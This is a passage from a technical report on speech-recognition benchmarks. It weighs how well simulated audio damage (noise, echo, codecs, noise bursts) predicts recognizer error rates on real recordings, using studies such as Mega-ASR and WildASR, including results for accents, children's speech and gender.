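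A single severity number sets every corruption parameter in a clip. Xie and colleagues want to avoid incoherent mixtures, such as extremely strong reverberation with almost no noise, but speech recorded in an empty church can have that combination.

They used 2.4 million such clips to train Mega-ASR, a modified version of Qwen3-ASR. On VOiCES, the average WER fell from 8.9% to 7.4%, and for distant babble in room 4 it fell from 54.0% to 45.7%. They also collected 1,500 real clips in English and Mandarin from the internet and from 16 volunteers:

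| Damage in the real clips | Qwen3-ASR | Mega-ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | 7.5% | 6.3% |
| Strong echo | 10.4% | 8.6% |
| Re-recording | 9.6% | 7.7% |
| Dropouts | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| Mixed | 3.3% | 2.7% |
| Obstruction | 1.7% | 1.6% |
| Distance | 2.2% | 2.4% |
| Electronic distortion | 1.5% | 1.7% |

This is good evidence that simulated damage can resemble real damage, since training on simulated damage improved the model's results on real damaged recordings. It is weaker evidence for simulators in general, because Xie and colleagues kept adjusting theirs against real recordings until training on its output worked best. Nobody has tuned the corruptions in Speech Robust Bench this way. The gains are also limited to damaged sound. On VoxPopuli, which has little of it, Mega-ASR's WER was 7.4%, against 6.3% for the original model, so Xie and colleagues use a small classifier to send clean recordings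 to the original model.

The same benchmark has 3,500 simulated clips with the same kinds of damage, so we can check whether the seven existing recognizers rank in the same order on simulated and real clips. The rank correlation, calculated for this report from the published results, is 0.79 for strong echo and for re-recording, 0.68 for mixtures and for dropouts, 0.64 for noise and 0.61 for electronic distortion. It is only 0.25 for distance and 0.21 for obstruction, where most recognizers make so few errors that chance can reorder them.

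These figures are imprecise because they come from only seven recognizers, but individual results show that WER in simulated noise can be a poor guide to WER in real noise. GPT-4o Transcribe had a WER of 46% in simulated noise and 13% in real noise, while Kimi-Audio had 15% in simulated noise and 35% in real noise.

Heavy damage also changes the kind of mistakes recognizers make. During training, Xie and colleagues saw mostly word confusions while the WER was below 30%. Above that, the model omitted or made up whole sentences. In one example of distant speech, Qwen3-ASR returned nothing, for a WER of 100%. Gemini 3 Pro returned fluent sentences unrelated to the recording and got a better WER of 86%, though few users would prefer that output.

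### Damage to the sound and differences between speakers

Some simulations are close to real corruptions by construction. A telephone codec is software, so running G.711 on a clean file does just what a phone network's encoder would do to it. This leaves out other parts of a real call, such as the caller's cheap microphone, the traffic and the lost packets, but a benchmark can add those too. Rooms and background noise are harder to simulate, though the AMI comparison suggests that simulated versions rank recognizers in roughly the right order.

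Filters and added noise can't simulate an accent, because they don't turn one pronunciation into another. Results on room effects and accented English are highly correlated (0.90 across the 21 recognizers), probably because recognizers with varied training data do well on both. This correlation does not make one a safe predictor of the other. Canary lost less accuracy to simulated room effects in Spanish than most of the other models did, and none of its scores on corrupted audiobooks predicted its collapse on accented Spanish.

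Even the direction of a bias can depend on the dataset. Shah and colleagues compared error rates for women and men across their scenarios and found that the recognizers, on average, did relatively worse for women on LibriSpeech and the Spanish audiobooks but relatively worse for men on TED talks, Common Voice and AMI. The TED and AMI test sets have only 16 speakers each, so a few individuals could account for some of this. But anyone who had applied simulated corruptions only to LibriSpeech would have reported a bias against women without seeing that it can reverse on other datasets.

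Tay and colleagues designed WildASR to keep these factors apart. All its speech comes from real people. They add simulated corruptions to conversations and sentences read aloud, but leave recordings of children, older adults and people with accents unaltered. They also include very short remarks, recordings that stop mid-sentence, and speakers who switch languages. They tested seven recognizers, including Whisper large-v3, GPT-4o Transcribe and Gemini 3 Pro.

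A system's good result for one group of speakers does little to predict its result for another. In English, Scribe V1 and GPT-4o Transcribe had the lowest error rates on accented speech (2.2% and 2.6%) and the highest on children's speech (29.3% and 29.4%). All seven systems had low error rates on older adults' speech (0.2% to 2.9%).

Children's speech is a useful test of simulation because software can imitate its most obvious difference from adult speech, the higher pitch. Tay and colleagues had a speech synthesizer read transcripts of children's speech in a childlike voice. Whisper large-v3 got 3.7% of the words wrong on the synthetic speech and 21.7% wrong on the real children. The synthesizer captured the pitch but not the hesitations and unsteady pronunciation, which a pitch-shift corruption would also miss. The English set has only 300 clips, totaling 20 minutes, but a gap of 18 points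 is too large to attribute to the small sample. A better synthesizer might narrow the gap.

Spontaneous speech can also change how much harm the same damage does. The bursts of noise that Tay and colleagues inserted between fragments of speech barely affected read sentences but were disastrous in most of the conversations:

| Language | Read speech, clean | Increase from noise bursts | Conversation, clean | Increase from noise bursts |
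|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4.1% | +2.5 | 19.9% | +67.7 |
| Chinese | 7.8% | +5.4 | 14.6% | +10.3 |
| Japanese | 5.1% | +5.0 | 19.7% | +118.9 |
| Korean | 5.9% | +6.8 | 19.5% | +121.0 |

Increases of more than 100 points mean that the recognizers output a lot of text that nobody spoke. The material was much easier for human listeners, whose error rate averaged 4.7% across WildASR.

On read speech, the noise bursts look like one of the milder corruptions in WildASR. Speech Robust Bench and *Whisper-RIR-Mega* apply simulated damage only to prepared speech, so their tests could easily miss a failure like this. Applying the same corruptions to recorded conversations would take little extra work, because AMI's lapel recordings already come with transcripts.
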